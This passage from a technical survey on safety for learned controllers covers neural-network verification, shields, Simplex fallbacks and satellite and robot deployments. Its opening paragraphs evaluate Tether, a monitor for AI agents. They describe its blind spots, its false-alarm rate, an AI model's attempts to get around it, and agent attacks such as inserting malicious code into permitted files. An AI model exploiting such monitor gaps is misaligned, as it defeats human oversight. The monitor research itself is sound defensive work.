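The formula for clean trials puts the upper bound on Tether's miss rate at about 0.9%, but it assumes that the 344 harmful runs were independent. Of those runs, 199 came from a benchmark with only four different harmful tasks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 199 different tasks would. The rules were also refined on benchmark runs until they no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate may be higher than 4.7% on new kinds of work.

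Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack if one run in 1,000 is an attack. Of the 74 false alarms in the test, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, and 7 involved websites that the task had not mentioned. A user might want to hear about some of these. The other 17 occurred when a command such as a text search opened confidential files. System calls don't show whether the command used the files' contents, so Tether treats the contents as used.

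The authors used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven properties of their rules, including that secret data never reaches an outside website. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into the right actions. To test that assumption, the authors had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around Tether in a small artificial environment. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, which fixed the gaps. Tether also depends on the computer's kernel, as an ordinary sandbox does.

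The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and had a translation. Tether does not yet follow data through databases or background processes that keep running after a command ends. It can block both completely, but many ordinary software projects need them. The method that records system calls was also slow enough to delay the experiments.

An agent can carry out some attacks without breaking any rule about files or websites, for example by inserting a malicious line into a program it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. They suggest adding an AI classifier for such cases, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

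## What can be proved about a learned policy before it is switched on?

A sandbox is little help with the drone's network, because the motor commands that could crash the drone are the same ones that fly it. Trial flights give only a statistical bound, which holds only for conditions like those in the trials. For some networks, engineers can instead prove a statement about every input in a chosen range, for example that the policy never commands a descent when the drone is less than three metres above the ground.

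Reading the weights rarely settles such a question. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's four weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. From any one of them, you might expect the output to depend on the input, yet y is always 0. The effect of one weight depends on the others, and most networks have thousands or millions of them. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Relusplitter that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to analyse.

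A verifier for neural networks works on statements of this form:

For every input x in a set X, the output π(x) lies in a set Y.

Here π is the policy, X is the precondition and Y is the postcondition. Testing every input is impractical. A network with five inputs, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10¹⁵ input combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second.

### Interval propagation by hand

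The simplest method, interval propagation, is the interval analysis from the steel-mill audit, applied to neurons instead of program variables. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Step | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | ReLU(x) | [0, 1] |
| Second neuron | ReLU(x) | [0, 1] |
| Output y | Lowest: 0 − 1. Highest: 1 − 0 | [−1, 1] |

The range [−1, 1] is far too wide. Interval propagation records each neuron's range but not that the two neurons always have the same value, so it allows for an impossible case in which one is 1 and the other is 0. The range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every possible output and some impossible ones.

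The method is therefore sound but incomplete. If the rule is that y must stay between −2 and 2, the calculation proves that the network obeys it. If the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, the network still obeys the rule, but the calculation can't determine whether it does.

### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

A better method, linear relaxation, bounds each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) = x, so the method gives the exact output, x − x = 0.

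The calculation is harder if x can be anything from −1 to 1, because ReLU then has a bend in the middle. Two lines enclose it:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The output can be at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and at least −1/2. Interval propagation would again give [−1, 1], a range twice as wide. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, but in this example a slope of 0 or 1 would give the same range as interval propagation. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically to get the tightest bounds it can.

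Splitting the input at the bend removes the remaining error. If x is at most 0, both neurons give 0, and if x is at least 0, both give x, so the output is 0 in either case.

Each neuron with a bend inside its range can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole input set, split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop each case once they have proved it. They also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

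### From one decision to a closed loop

Limits on each command do not prove that the drone stays at least two metres above the ground, because each command changes the drone's height, which changes the policy's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop.

Suppose a tiny network reads the height h in metres and sets a climbing speed every half-second:

u = ReLU(5 − h) − ReLU(h − 5)

The drone starts at a height h between four and six metres. The policy outputs u = 5 − h, so the drone climbs when it is below five metres and descends when it is above. A gust w can also move it by up to half a metre in each step, so its next height is h + u/2 + w.

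The reachable set is the set of all states in which the system could be at a given step. Interval propagation can estimate it by first calculating the range of u and then adding the ranges of h, u/2 and w:

| Step | Estimated range of heights | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 6 m | 4 to 6 m |
| 1 | 3 to 7 m | 4 to 6 m |
| 2 | 1.5 to 8.5 m | 4 to 6 m |

After two steps, the estimate includes heights below two metres, although the drone can never go that low. The ranges leave out the link between height and command, so they include cases where a drone at six metres is ordered to climb. The error also grows with every step.

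Substituting the policy into the physics before calculating any ranges solves the problem here. The next height becomes h/2 + 2.5 + w, which gives four to six metres at every step. Verifiers can do something similar by treating many steps as one long calculation, or they can split the set of starting states. Both methods take more computing time, and large networks are still difficult to verify. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) analysed a planner with three layers of 256 neurons. Its real paths stayed within a limited area, but the calculated sets grew without limit.

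### Barrier certificates

Reachable sets usually cover only the steps that someone has calculated. A barrier certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, so that the states with B ≤ 0 form a region the system never leaves. For the drone, one such function is B(h) = |h − 5| − 2, the distance from five metres minus two. It has to satisfy three conditions:

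| Applies to | Condition | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | B is at most 0 | Between 4 and 6 m, B is at most −1 |
| Unsafe states | B is above 0 | Below 2 m, B is above 1 |
| Each step | If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever the disturbance | The distance from 5 m is at most 2 m. The policy halves it to 1 m and a gust adds at most 0.5 m, so B is at most −0.5 |

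The drone starts in the region where B is at most 0, no step can take it out of that region, and the region contains no unsafe states. It therefore never drops below two metres, however long it flies.

Finding a suitable B is difficult. Engineers often train a second network to serve as the certificate, then must prove that the trained function meets the conditions in every state. Each condition concerns at most one step, so an ordinary network verifier can attempt the proof. If the proof fails, a system can still check the step condition during operation for the states it reaches.

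### Results from the verification competitions

Network verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a rule for the outputs and a time limit. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved that the rule held in 1,982 and found counterexamples in 1,182. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 questions from a smaller collection.

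The winner's results on six sets of questions from 2026 show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Rule | Time per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller with a stability certificate | 275 | The controller is stable | About 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
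| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the label | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few possible inputs. The vision-transformer set excludes questions that a basic method could already prove.

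Tools for checking small controllers have improved substantially. In the original ACAS Xu study, questions took between seconds and days, and some runs did not finish. Three tools now settle all 186 questions in less than two minutes each. Another set of questions, cersyve, concerns learned safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Each network combines the certificate, the policy and the physics, and the rule being checked must hold throughout the permitted range of states. Three tools settled all 12 questions and found half of the certificates invalid.

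Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe a competition for verifying closed loops over many steps in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that applies branch and bound to the competition's 12 problems, in which a system must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. CLIPPER solved an aircraft problem with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six, both of which the established tool CORA had left undecided. Even these problems, which are among the largest in the collection, are far smaller in scale than a modern image classifier.

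Verifiers also make mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code.

These counts may miss false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance and reject a reported proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer questions, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the designers of that set had removed most questions with a known counterexample, and ACT received ten penalties on other sets. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code.

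Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could break a rule on one computer and not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. A policy proved to obey a rule in exact arithmetic may therefore break it by a tiny margin on the drone's own processor.

### A small controller for a large motion planner

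Many robots now use generative motion planners, large networks that propose a path from an image, a written instruction or a starting position. These planners often have millions of parameters, while Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for closed-loop proofs at a few hundred neurons. Their method, SaGe-MP, avoids analysing the planner at all:

1. The planner proposes a path, which the method then treats as fixed.
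2. A small network with fewer than 100 neurons steers the robot along the path.
3. A verifier calculates the reachable sets for this small network and the robot's physics, for every starting state in a chosen range and every disturbance up to a given size.
4. If all the sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the path goes into a library.
5. During operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar one from the library.

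The planner still influences where the robot goes, but the robot follows only verified paths. If the library has few paths, the closest match may differ considerably from the planner's proposal. If a proportion p of the planner's paths would be close enough, and the planner has proposed C paths for the library, the probability that the library contains a close match is at least 1 − e^(−pC). For p = 10%, 30 proposals give a probability of 95%. This formula assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the nearby paths can be verified.

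The authors tested two kinds of planner on a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane:

| Planner | Safe when the drone followed the path directly | Safe with the small controller, without verification | Safe with verified paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model (126 paths) | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow-matching model (108 paths) | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |

The last column reflects selection as well as better control, because the method discards every path it can't verify. Selection mattered even more for paths that Gemini 2.5 Pro planned from images and text. Only 16% of 50 trials were safe when the controller followed these paths without verification.

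Nath and colleagues also tested a learned safety filter, a network trained to work like a barrier certificate and override commands that appear unsafe. When a simulated wheeled robot was steered along a planned path with this filter, only 46.4% of 1,000 runs remained safe. Training had enforced the barrier conditions only in a sample of states, so the filter could fail in the states between them. The verified controller was safe from every starting state in the same range. This test of one filter on one task does not show how well learned filters work in general, but it does show that a filter can fail in more than half of runs when nobody has proved its barrier conditions.

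In another test, a million random simulations of a quadcopter flight produced only seven collisions. The calculated reachable set overlapped the obstacle, so the verifier flagged the path without finding any of them. An overlap can also be a false alarm, because the calculated set is larger than the true one.

Verification took about two minutes for the simpler quadcopter. For a full three-dimensional one with 12 state variables, it took 36 minutes to verify five seconds of flight. This is too slow when the robot needs a path immediately, but engineers can calculate the sets in advance. In one test, checking a collection of stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds.

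### Calculating the probability of failure

Some systems cannot be safe in every case. A blood bank can run out of platelets on a day of exceptional demand, whatever its ordering policy. A useful specification for such a system limits the probability of failure, and probabilistic model checking can calculate that probability exactly for a given model.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the idea with a four-state system. Under one policy, the system moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.7, and from state 1 to the "empty" state with probability 0.2. This is the only way to become empty, so the probability of doing so is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If the policy instead chooses the other action in state 0, the system becomes empty immediately with probability 0.6 and reaches state 1 with probability 0.4, which raises the total to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%.

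To check a trained policy network, COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds every state that could follow to a model, along with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. A standard model checker then calculates the probability of failure.

Gross applied COOL-MC to a network that orders platelets, which expire after about five days. The network's inputs include the day of the week, the pending order and the stock of each age. The complete model has 1,684,220 states, but the analysis of shortages needs to cover only the 5,209 that the policy can reach.

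A learned policy can meet a reasonable-looking limit and still be far worse than necessary. The network had a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps (100 days) and a 1.1% probability of filling the store completely, which can lead to waste. It would pass a rule that allows a 5% risk of running out. But the complete model was small enough for the model checker to calculate an optimal policy, whose risk of running out was about 3 in 10 billion.

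The same method can answer more detailed questions. In about half the cases where the blood bank ran out, its stock had never before fallen below five units, so staff would have had no warning. When Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of six and repeated the calculation without retraining the network, neither risk changed much.

COOL-MC needs a limited number of separate states and actions. It would work for blood counted in whole units, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. Engineers would first have to divide them into steps, and the number of states would grow rapidly.

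### Turning a policy into readable code

Engineers can also replace a network with a program that is easier to analyse. A common choice is a decision tree, which selects an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that decision trees have their own verification methods. People can also read the trees as if-then rules. The model-written steel-mill controllers needed no conversion because they were already readable code.

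The policy that keeps the drone near five metres could become a single rule: climb at one metre per second below five metres, and otherwise descend at one metre per second. Between three and seven metres, this rule's command differs from the network's by at most one metre per second, which changes the drone's height after each step by at most half a metre. The barrier certificate still holds, but only just, because the drone is at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 metres from the five-metre height after a step.

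The simpler policy is safe but flies less smoothly. In still air, the network holds the drone at five metres, while the rule makes it bob between 4.5 and 5 metres. A tree with four outputs instead of two would halve the largest error. But a tree that divides each of a policy's 12 inputs into four ranges may need up to 4¹² outputs, or about 17 million, which is too many for anyone to read. The loss of accuracy depends on the policy and the size of the tree, so engineers have to measure it for each conversion.

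They can avoid the loss by keeping the network and proving that it stays close to a simpler model. A set of questions in VNN-COMP 2026 does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The simpler model uses a separate linear formula for each region of inputs:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

Nine tools settled all 60 questions and found that the network stayed within the margins in 59 of them. Engineers can then analyse the formulas and treat the margins as an additional disturbance. The aircraft's controller uses camera images, so the designers added a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The proofs cover only the images this second network can generate, so they do not apply to glare on a wet runway if the network cannot generate it.

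### A correct model and correct sensing

A closed-loop proof applies to a real machine only if the model describes that machine correctly. The proof for the drone near five metres assumes that a gust moves it by at most half a metre per step. If a gust can move it by 1.2 metres, the distance from five metres can reach 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 metres, and the certificate no longer holds. Physical changes to the machine can also make the model wrong. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, point out that wear and faults can change how an aircraft responds to commands.

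Nath and colleagues assume a known limit on disturbances. In some of their tests, they modeled the vehicle with a trained network, so those proofs apply to the network and not directly to the vehicle. Gross's probabilities rely on demand figures from one Dutch blood bank, and the model leaves out days when demand exceeds 20 units.

The policy's inputs must also be correct. Gross assumes that the network receives the exact stock levels. Emami and colleagues note that many aircraft and other machines cannot measure every variable their controllers need, so engineers have to estimate some from other measurements.

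Suppose the drone's height sensor reads 2.5 metres too high. The policy then holds the drone at 2.5 metres instead of 5, and two downward gusts in a row take it to 1.75 metres, below the limit. The sensor still reads 4.25 metres, so a check that uses the same sensor would not detect the violation.

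## How is a policy kept safe on its first run when the proof is missing?

When nobody can prove that a learned policy is safe, engineers can place a guard between the policy and the machine that overrides the policy when something unsafe may be about to happen. The policy's network can be far too large for a verifier, because the guard works without analysing it. The guard and whatever takes over from the policy must be trustworthy, but both can be simple enough to analyse in advance.

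A guard can watch the state of the machine, restrict each action, or check a whole plan before the machine follows it.

### Switching to a fallback controller in time

In the Simplex architecture, a learned policy normally runs the machine, with a simple, trusted controller as a fallback. A monitor tracks the machine's state and selects which of the two is in control. It must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover, usually well before the machine breaks a rule.

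Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres above the ground and is descending at 4 metres per second. The fallback can reduce that speed by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 4² / (2 × 4) = 2 metres to stop the descent. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at a height of 4 metres or more. If it switched at the 2-metre limit, the drone would reach the ground.

Even four metres is too low if the monitor checks only ten times a second. Between two checks, a faulty policy could accelerate the drone downwards at 5 metres per second squared. The drone would fall 0.43 metres and reach 4.5 metres per second, and the fallback would then need another 2.53 metres to stop it. The monitor must therefore switch at about 2 + 0.43 + 2.53 = 4.96 metres.

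In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) apply the design to a real pendulum, which a motor has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and two speeds. The monitor calculates an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

P is a table of numbers chosen so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state whose index is below 1. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still.

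| Index | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Rises to 1 | Switches to the fallback |
| Between 0.1 and 1 | Leaves the current controller in charge |
| Falls below 0.1 | Returns control to the network |

The wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching, which can itself make a machine unstable.

The network runs under Linux, and separation software keeps it apart from the monitor and the fallback on the same computer. The network has no direct access to the motor. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. This check is useful because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. In one test, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

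The monitor checks only the current state, so one bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, as in the drone example. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires a prediction one step ahead. They left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. In simulation, they also tested states at the edge of the estimated region, varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from all of them, but testing a sample of states cannot rule out exceptions.

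### Blocking risky actions with a shield

A shield restricts the policy's actions. To do this, it needs a model of the environment, which software uses to calculate the risk of each action in each state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines this risk as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the policy takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.

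A pre-shield removes actions above a set limit before the policy chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose, then replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one. The post-shield works with any policy, but the pre-shield needs one that can accept a list of allowed actions.

Suppose a drone carries parcels across a windy yard. Route A has a crash risk of 0.10, route B has a risk of 0.01, and waiting on the ground has no risk. If the risk limit is 0.05, a pre-shield removes route A and leaves the policy to choose between route B and waiting.

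If every available action exceeds the risk limit, the shield that Pranger and Könighofer describe allows the least risky one. If a drone could only choose between A and a riskier action, the shield would allow A, even though A carries twice the permitted risk.

A limit on each action also does not limit the risk of a whole run. The calculated risk of B assumes that the drone behaves as safely as possible after crossing, which here means waiting forever. A delivery drone will instead cross again. If the crossings are independent, the probability of at least one crash in n crossings is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

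| Crossings by route B | Probability of at least one crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

The shield would approve each of the 100 crossings.

### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A shield that keeps the total risk below 5% has to take earlier actions into account. Even then, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can always enforce a limit on the total risk without interfering with some safe policies.

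Suppose the wind comes from the north or the south with equal probability, and the drone then either waits or makes one flight with a crash risk of 0.10. The limit on total crash risk is 0.05.

| Policy | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly only in a north wind | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Fly only in a south wind | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Fly in either wind | 0.10 | No |

When the wind is from the north and the policy outputs a command to fly, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in a south wind. If the shield blocks the flight, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If it allows flights in both winds, it also allows the third policy, which is unsafe. If it allows flights in only one wind, it blocks one of the two safe policies.

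Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow some safe policies and add more only while the total limit still holds. One version starts with only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices that the policy made or requested, and adds those that keep even the riskiest allowed policy within the limit. The shield must not update during a run, because in the wind example it could then allow a flight in whichever wind happened to blow, which amounts to the third policy.

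They tested the shields on a simulated delivery drone whose policy pursued its reward without regard to safety. With a total limit of 20%, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | All |
| Allows no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limits the added risk of each action | 24.0% | Practically all |
| Limits total risk, built during use | 16.0% | 53.8% |
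| Limits total risk, built from earlier runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The limit on individual actions had no effect here. The shields that limited total risk kept it within 20% and still allowed more than half of the actions. With a stricter limit of 5%, they allowed only about a quarter. The shield built during use handled roughly 700 decisions a second on this model, which is fast enough for many machines.

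*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which gives the policy a "violation budget", the remaining probability of failure it is allowed. Before each step, the policy must divide this budget among the situations that could follow. In the wind example, it could assign 0.10 to a north wind and nothing to a south wind, because 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. This removes the dilemma because the division is fixed before the wind is known.

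For the delivery drone, a crash uses up a budget of 1. If the budget before a crossing is b, the budget b′ after a successful one follows from

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × b′ = b

| Successful crossings so far | Remaining budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% |
| 1 | 4.04% |
| 2 | 3.07% |
| 3 | 2.09% |
| 4 | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.10% |

A sixth crossing would need a budget of at least 1%, so the shield blocks it. The policy could still decide at random, crossing with a probability of about 10% and otherwise waiting.

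### When the probabilities are only estimates

These calculations assume that the crash risk of route B is exactly 1%. In practice, someone has to estimate it. Suppose the drone crashed in 10 of 1,000 simulated crossings. The estimate is 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A robust shield uses the worst value in the interval, here 1.8% per crossing, so a budget of 5% allows two crossings instead of five. With 1,000 crashes in 100,000 simulated crossings, the upper end falls to about 1.06%, and the budget allows four.

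Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this method in simulated video streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, comparing it with a shield that treated the estimates as exact. That shield often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, but their policies earned less reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals were at first so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. The safety measurements came from only 15 test episodes per training run, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

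If the simulator's gusts are gentler than those in the real yard, more samples make the shield's estimate more precise without correcting its error.

### Plans that always include a safe stop

Machines that plan several seconds ahead can use a fail-safe planner. It executes a new plan only after verifying it together with a safe stop, and otherwise follows the last verified plan. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe such a planner for automated cars:

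1. The car starts in a safe state with a verified stopping manoeuvre in memory.
2. The planner proposes a short stretch of driving, followed by a new stopping manoeuvre.
3. A verifier calculates the reachable sets of other traffic and checks that the whole proposal avoids them.
4. If the proposal passes, the car drives the short stretch and stores the new stop. If no proposal passes, it carries out the stored stop.

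Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, plans every half-second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Bushes at a junction hide a side road whose traffic has right of way. Each proposal covers 5 metres of driving followed by 10 metres of braking.

| Distance to the junction | Where the proposed stop ends | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 3 m before the junction | Drives 5 m and stores the stop |
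| 13 m | 2 m inside the junction | Rejects the proposal and carries out the stored stop, ending 3 m before the junction |

If the side road comes into view and is empty, the verifier can approve a plan that continues across the junction.

To account for vehicles that the car cannot see, the method places an imaginary vehicle at every relevant edge of the sensors' view and assumes it could be travelling at any speed up to a chosen maximum, such as 110% of the speed limit. The guarantee does not cover hidden vehicles that go faster.

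### LeLaR's first run in orbit

A satellite is a difficult place for a first run because nobody can reach it to repair a mistake. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that controls which way the 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube points. InnoCube has been in orbit since January 2025 and turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up one wheel, the satellite rotates in the opposite direction.

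The network learned entirely in simulation by trial and error. To prepare it for differences between the simulation and the real satellite, the team varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber. The wheel controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Once a second, it calculates a command for each wheel, which takes about 38 milliseconds on the satellite's small processor.

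A separate program, the Safety Cage, ran in parallel with the controller. The team had analysed what a faulty controller could do and identified fast rotation as the main danger, because it could strain the antennas and disrupt communication and solar power. The main limits were:

| Quantity | First run | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (three axes) | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 rpm | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm |
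| Change in wheel speed | 50 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
| Rotation of the satellite | 20° per second on each axis | 20° per second on each axis |

The software reduced excessive wheel commands to the permitted values, much as a post-shield replaces a forbidden action. If a measurement still exceeded a limit, the Safety Cage switched the controller off and left the satellite idle. Idling was a suitable fallback for this Simplex design because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. Only the operators could restart the experiment.

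The experiments also had to be short. At first, the team could command them only live, during passes over the ground station that lasted at most about 12 minutes. The original network also controlled electromagnets that slow the wheels by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but fully testing this function would have taken more than half an hour, so the team ran only the part that controls the wheels. Later, the satellite could carry out a stored list of commands unsupervised, but safety and power requirements limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

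The first run took place on 30 October 2025. The satellite came within 1° of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of recorded data. This version of the policy had not been trained with the reduced wheel limits. It had also been trained without a limit on rotation, so a larger turn might have triggered the Safety Cage. The team then trained it further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10° per second.

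The real satellite differed from the simulation in several ways:

- After start-up, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay varied from wheel to wheel.
- At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds, and its measured speed could jump by more than 150 rpm.
- The satellite was more magnetic than expected, and the team could use only one of two sets of electromagnets to compensate.

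The simulation did not include the wheel faults. The magnetic error remained within the range that the team had varied in training.

In December, the retrained network performed one series of seven identical turns and another of six different ones. It came within 1° of the target every time, but 12 of the 13 turns took longer than in simulation. The identical turns took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit and 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. InnoCube's standard controller came within 1° in only 3 of the 7 identical turns and 2 of the 6 different ones. The comparison was uneven because the standard controller had been tuned for much looser requirements. It also moved more smoothly than the network.

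No experiment triggered the Safety Cage, so the flights show that the network stayed within its limits, but not whether the cage would have stopped a real failure in time. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 turns in detail. Even if these were independent trials, 16 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

### Astrobee

Another team relied on increasingly realistic tests. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report the first use of a policy trained by trial and error to control a free-flying robot in space. The robot, Astrobee, is a cube about 30 cm wide that uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. The policy, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, replaced the robot's standard controller for position and orientation.

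The policy passed through four stages:

1. In the training simulator, it reached 92% of random targets to within 10 cm and 20°. An earlier version, trained without a gradual increase in difficulty, reached fewer than 10%.
2. It flew in a NASA simulator that runs the robot's own control software.
3. It controlled an equivalent robot floating on air above a granite table, both with and without an extra arm. The table allowed movement in only two dimensions and rotation around one axis.
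4. On the space station, it left the dock, moved, turned and docked again.

When it left the dock, the robot stopped short of its half-metre target, but within the permitted error.

The team tested the Astrobee policy on real hardware, using the granite table, before the flight. InnoCube's network had no such test, but it had the Safety Cage. The Astrobee paper describes no monitor that could override the policy. The policy also had known failures, missing 8% of targets in its own training simulator. Missing a target is not necessarily dangerous, but a monitor could have limited the consequences of a worse error.

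### Unsafe fallbacks and wrong measurements

A guard can make things worse if its fallback is unsafe. Doing nothing is safe for a satellite with enough power, but a drone would fall. Stopping is usually safe for a car, though not on a railway crossing. Engineers therefore need evidence that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor might activate it. For a simple controller, that evidence can be a barrier certificate or a calculation like the one behind the pendulum's index.

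InnoCube's idle state has its own risk, because the satellite later switches off its wheels to save power, and a wheel that slows down passes its momentum to the satellite. Based on the published figures, and assuming the satellite is otherwise still, a wheel at the original limit of 500 rpm could make the satellite turn at about 17° per second around its long axis. At the later limit of 700 rpm, the satellite could turn at about 24° per second, which exceeds the Safety Cage's limit. The team could avoid this by slowing the wheels with the electromagnets first.

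The monitor also needs correct measurements. InnoCube's Safety Cage mainly monitored wheel speed, which the satellite did not always measure correctly. In one test, the reading jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change. Such errors occurred mainly below 350 rpm, so the faulty readings were unlikely to reach the limits of 700 and 1,500 rpm. At higher speeds, a similar error could have caused a false alarm or hidden a real violation.

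The satellite's orientation was less certain still. During the experiments, the software calculated it only by adding up the rotations that the gyroscopes measured. The network, the monitoring software and the published results all depended on these gyroscopes, so none of them could have revealed a slow drift. A separate sensor, such as a camera that recognises stars, would have made it possible to check the gyroscopes, but InnoCube does not have one. The fail-safe planner for cars similarly depends on an accurate map, the car's correct position on it, and reliable detection of other vehicles.

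### The price of caution

Guards usually reduce performance because they allow for things that may never happen. The car in the example brakes for a possible hidden vehicle even if the side road is empty. Orzechowski and colleagues expect their method to make automated cars more cautious in the early years, and consider this acceptable if it leads to earlier legal approval and more trust. InnoCube's later limit on changes in wheel speed was less than a third of what the wheels could do, which restricted how quickly the satellite could start and stop a turn.

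Better information can make these safeguards less restrictive. A car with a wider view has fewer hidden vehicles to allow for, and a shield with more samples can use narrower intervals. Operators can also start with tight limits and relax them after successful runs, as InnoCube's team did, but they then need to recheck the fallback under the new limits.

During training, a guard can even improve performance. In one test by Pranger and Könighofer, a policy had to reach a goal in a grid patrolled by an opponent. With a shield that allowed no risk of capture, the policy quickly learned to reach the goal. Without the shield, the opponent kept catching it and it never learned an effective route. The shield had an exact model of this small grid, including every move the opponent could make, but a drone in a windy yard has no such model.

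## What changes when each part is checked only when it is first used?

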